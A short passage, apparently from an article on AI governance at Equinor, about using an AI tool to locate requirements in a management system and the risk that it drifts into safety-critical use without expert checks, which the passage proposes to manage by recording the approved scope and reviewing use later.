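The difficult cases are tools that look low-risk when the company buys them. Ludvigsen believes in using AI to find the right requirement in Equinor's management system faster, with experts judging whether the requirement is correct and the interpretation sound. With that check, a small group could reasonably introduce the tool. But if technicians later consult it at night before opening a valve, with no expert to ask, it has become part of a safety-critical task. Whoever approved the small group should write down the use that approval covers and check after a few months how people actually use the tool.
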